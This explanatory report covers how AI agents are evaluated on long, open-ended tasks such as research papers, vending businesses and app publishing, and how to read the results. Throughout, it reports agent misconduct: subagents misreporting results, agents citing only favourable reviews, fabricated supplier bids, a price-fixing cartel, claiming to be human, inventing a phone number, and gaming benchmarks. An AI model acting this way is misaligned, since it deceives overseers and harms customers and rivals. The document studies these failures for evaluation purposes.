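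Larger models showed the same self-conditioning. Models that reasoned before answering showed less of it and also completed much longer tasks in a single turn. The experiment used models from 2025 and simple tasks with a known plan, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in the agents of late 2026. It does suggest that clearing an agent's record and keeping only checked notes could help. In FutureSim, the researchers' own harness cleared the context every day and improved the weaker models' results, but it also changed several other things.

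### Predicting long-task success from short tests

Long tests are expensive because researchers must write the tasks, pay people to do them and run the agents several times. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues propose testing simpler skills that long tasks depend on, such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They use software to generate small tests of each skill.

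One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. A test of about ten steps also correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds of steps. If such results hold up, developers could check a new model cheaply before they pay for a full evaluation.

The link may exist because generally capable models do well on almost every test. Researchers who try several short tests and highlight the best also tend to overstate how well it predicts. If the correlation of 0.95 came from ten models, for example, the true figure could be as low as about 0.8 even without that selection. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

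SWE-bench also measures average success on problems that take much less time than months of forecasting. An agent that adapts well over ten steps can still come to rely on a mistaken note after a thousand. To show that short tests predict reliability on long tasks, researchers would have to publish predictions for a new model before running it many times on each long task. They would then compare those predictions with the model's average success rate and the share of tasks it completes in every run.

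## Open-ended work that has no answer key

Most tests of long tasks use work that a program can mark as a success or failure, but much valuable work, such as research, can't be marked this way. In 2026, two agents given unpublished research questions handled all the engineering, but the expert judges rejected both papers.

### Why open-ended work is hard to test

A test needs a fixed task, a rule for scoring the result, and runs that are similar enough to compare. In open-ended work, the agent partly chooses the task, many different results can be good, and the world may change between runs.

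An agent can change the task partway through. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to design an alarm for a certain kind of failure in machine-learning models. When its early designs didn't work, it instead wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. A grader then has to decide whether the agent answered the question or gave up on it. The instructions can't simply forbid negative answers, because a negative answer is sometimes correct.

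Experts also disagree about which results are good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

Runs are hard to compare when an agent works in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent publish an iPhone app, which meant waiting ten days for Apple's decision. An agent that repeated the task a year later might face different rules and could read the published logs of the first attempt. If it did better, nobody could be sure how much of the improvement came from the agent.

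An agent that is free to choose what it does can still be scored in some cases. An agent running a simulated shop chooses what to sell, but its bank balance provides a clear score, as recorded answers do in FutureSim. Scoring is hardest in fields like research, where no single outcome captures what people want from the work.

### Two unpublished research questions

In a method they call shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find their answer online or in its training data, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

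The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examined whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be measured and controlled as positions in a "trait space", by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper was about an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The alarm had to go off when the model became less accurate on new data, but ignore harmless changes, such as a rescaling of the numbers.

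The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for computing, full control of a virtual machine, and access to the open web. The researchers set a deadline of five days and later extended it to six. The agents could start subagents and have their drafts reviewed by a subagent and three outside AI tools.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

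The reviewers' scores were much less favourable (higher is better):

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to its logic. The agent had tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. It also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

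Both reviewers thought the agents had started well, with ideas similar to the reviewers' own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

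The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws, including the hand-picked data. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not redesign the experiments. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS, which has a nine-page limit, would have rejected them unread.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Their failures came from poor judgment about what to try next.

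### A second model and the limits of two cases

A weak harness can make a capable model look bad, so the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also ran experiments too small to settle the question, and its paper contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first agent. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left only a few hundred dollars of that for writing the paper. It did improve on the first agent by finding a real dataset with a shift in its data.

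The repeat makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or harness. But it used the same question, so it doesn't show how agents would do on other research. Two rejections in two attempts are also weak statistical evidence. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail both times 25% of the time, and a standard 95% bound rules out only success rates above 78%. Twelve colleagues had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If they were right, two rejections would happen about half the time.

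The logs add to the evidence from the rejection count by showing that agents abandoned promising ideas after weak tests, with most of their time and money left. Agents did the same in two pilot runs, and bad luck is unlikely to make several runs fail in the same way. But people who read logs can find what they expect. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclosed. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to give up a fixed idea.

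The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, also helped design the experiment. These conflicts could have lowered the scores by a point, but they are unlikely to explain an argument that generalised from a few failed attempts to all possible ones. When they published, Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's paper and detailed logs only for the Personas question, because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public.

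The experiment didn't give a human team the same six days, either. The original authors worked for months, so the results show that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not that people would have done better in a week. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped the agents much, because they didn't use the time they had. In a fairer comparison, human researchers would get the same question and deadline, and reviewers wouldn't know who wrote each paper.

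### Graders in place of an answer key

Evaluators who lack an answer key can use automatic tests, a rubric, another model or human experts to judge the work.

Automatic tests suit software best, but they miss a lot even there. SWE-bench gives agents real bugs from software projects and checks their fixes with automatic tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the projects' maintainers would reject many fixes that pass. Working code may still not be good enough for a project to use and maintain. Agents have also raised their scores by finding answers online and by exploiting bugs in the tests. Scores can also be too low, such as when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could otherwise do the job.

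Even a very good test result may be weak evidence that a whole program works. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. The compiler passed 99% of a standard set of difficult tests and compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Yet the first fault reported on the project's public page is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the short program beginners usually write first.

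A rubric divides a judgment into criteria that are marked separately. Kirgis and colleagues describe MLR-Bench, a test of AI research in which language models use rubrics to score both the stages of a project and the finished paper. Rubrics make grading more uniform, but they can give a fatal flaw too little weight. If a rubric gives one point for each of ten criteria, a paper with a well-written literature review and tidy code might score nine even though its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. The research agents made a similar mistake when they treated the reviewers' most damaging objections as no more serious than the minor ones.

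Language models can grade thousands of results cheaply, so they often replace human graders. OpenAI designed GDPval, a test of professional work, for expert graders, but most people report results from a version graded by a language model. Different AI judges can disagree about the same work. One outside tool that the two research agents used to review their work recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised heavily, and both agents cited the favourable reviews in their final reports. An agent that can choose among judges may give too much weight to the most favourable review.

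The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it judged the papers well or would reject any paper, because neither paper deserved acceptance. To find out, someone would have to give the reviewer a mixture of good and bad papers and see whether it could separate them.

Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but their time is expensive and their standards vary. Developers can exploit this variation by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The AI company Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reporting all three submissions is much more informative than reporting only the success,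 although one success in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### A simulated vending machine

Running a small business seems easier to score than research, because the owner can count the money. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each step was easy, but a run used more than 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

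Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a simple shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts agents with $500, runs for a simulated year, and scores a model by its average bank balance over five runs. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 (±$1,074), ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (±$2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (±$1,181).

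Some of these models may be ranked in the wrong order. If the margins are standard deviations between runs, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors of the averages, the lead is less than twice its standard error and could be luck. In either case, Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is far too small to show which of the two is better.

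Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Astra reached about a quarter of that. The estimate doesn't show how much an ordinary shopkeeper would make.

The bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while building a balance of $11,182. In a competitive version of the test, the older Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A real owner could face lawsuits over either. The scoring rule is clear, but it rewards behaviour that most owners would not want.

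### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real customers. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claude lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

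The shop became profitable in the second phase, with newer models and better tools. But people could still manipulate the agent, and it still had legal problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In a related trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost the money.

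| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Simulated customers and suppliers | Real customers, goods and money |
| Repeatability | Five runs of each model under the same rules | Models and tools changed between phases |
| Cost | Mostly the price of running the model | Stock, premises, staff time and trading losses as well |
| Variation between runs | Measured | Unknown |
| Latest result | $15,515 for the best model | A profit in the second phase |

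A profit in one office and heavy losses in another might reflect different models, different tools, or customers who were journalists and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper more than ordinary customers would. Repeated runs could separate these explanations, but they are expensive outside a simulation. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that, for a later experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent $100,000 to run it. Rent for that single run comes to $270,000 over the full lease.

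Simulated and real-world tests work best together. Andon Labs used problems from its real machines to make its simulation harder, and can now test every new model against those problems cheaply. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers know about. Few designers would have included customers who want tungsten cubes, for example, before real customers asked for them.

Some real settings allow repeated runs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees in four parallel versions of the same market. The employees exchanged goods based on only one version. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so comparing those two gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. This works for a market on a messaging system, but not for a physical shop, which can't be run in four parallel versions on the same street with the same customers.

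### Few, long, real tasks

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should learn from such experiments even though they can't repeat them often. They call them open-world evaluations and identify them by five features:

- The work takes place in a real setting, with live users or services.
- It would take a person days or weeks and involves many connected steps.
- There are only a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
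- People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.
- Researchers judge the agent mainly by reading its logs.

An evaluation doesn't need all five. The C compiler counts, although the agents built it in a closed environment.

In the group's own first example, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. People intervened five times, once because the agent lost track of login details it already had, and four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguard or a software crash.

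Recording only that the agent passed would have hidden several faults. When it had to enter a phone number on Apple's form, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store picture had obvious formatting errors. The logs also showed that the agent, without being told to, had changed how it waited for Apple and cut its costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

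Logs are useful in ordinary benchmarks too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that logs revealed some agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving a task, and others misusing credit cards when booking flights. But the logs of a long task can be hundreds of millions of tokens long, and reviewers may miss important events even with software to help. The researchers noticed the invented phone number only after the agent had submitted it, so they recommend having a second agent monitor the first as it works.

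They also recommend stating beforehand what a success would show, recording every human intervention, publishing logs and costs, and doing practice runs. The C compiler shows why success needs to be defined. Admirers judged it by how quickly it was built, with months of expert work finished in days, while critics judged it by professional standards, which it fell far below. Stating the goal beforehand would have settled which standard applied.

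### Whether small samples can rank systems

The main objection to open-world evaluations is that one or two runs can't show which agent is better. Kapoor and colleagues agree. Results can vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

More runs would solve the problem, but they would be expensive. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 80%, evaluators would need about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those 160 runs would cost about $160,000 at $1,000 each, the cost of the iPhone app, or about $3.2 million at $20,000 each, the cost of the C compiler.

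Kapoor and colleagues reply that these evaluations are meant to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, which gives companies and governments early warning of abilities that may soon be common. One well-documented success is enough to prove that something is possible, although estimating an average requires a large sample. After the app experiment, the researchers warned Apple that agents might soon flood its review system with submissions.

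This is a good reply when the agent succeeds. If an agent has a 10% chance of publishing an app, one success shows that app stores should prepare, since a spammer can keep trying. The reply is much weaker when the agent fails, because the same agent would fail nine times out of ten despite being able to do the job. It therefore doesn't work for the rejected research papers. The evidence that those failures were more than bad luck has to come from the logs and the repeat with another model.

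The reply also leaves out reliability, which most users need to know about. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success reveals little about a typical attempt, and suggest that evaluators who can afford it report the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in many tries. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to succeed every time.

### Records of agents at work

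Companies that already use agents run them on far more jobs than any evaluator could pay for. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one job in 100, evaluators need about 300 jobs in a row without a failure. A busy company might run that many in a day, but it can use them as evidence only if it can tell which jobs failed.

Anthropic does something like this with Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company has a language model judge whether open-ended sessions succeeded, and cites the rising success rate as evidence that AI is beginning to improve itself. The sessions involve real work, so this avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark. But the result depends on the judge:

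Share judged successful = f + (h − f) × true success rate

Here h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. If h is 90% and f is 20%, a rise in the true success rate from 50% to 70% appears as a rise from 55% to 69%, so the improvement looks smaller than it is. But if the true rate stays at 50% while a newer agent's failures become more convincing and f rises to 40%, the measured rate still climbs from 55% to 65%. Experts can estimate h and f by checking a random sample of sessions, but they would have to repeat this for each new model.

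Records also reflect which jobs people choose to give an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, and one job in ten is hard. Its overall success rate is 90.5%. If a newer agent succeeds on 97% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, and users trust it enough that half the jobs they give it are hard, the overall rate falls to 78.5%, although the newer agent is better at both. Companies therefore need to compare success rates on jobs of similar difficulty.

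Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that agents run in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, take requests from customers, and can pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking. Records from real businesses can reveal failures that no simulation included. But seven machines are a small sample, and people who work in AI may be unusually keen to trick an agent. Evaluators also need to record the help that agents receive, or a business that people repeatedly rescue will look reliable.

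Forecasting agents are easier to measure than agents that run shops or do research, because many of their forecasts can eventually be checked against a recorded outcome. To measure one, a company would have to save each forecast with its date and include runs that crashed or returned nothing. It could then report how often the agent gave a usable answer and how accurate those answers were.
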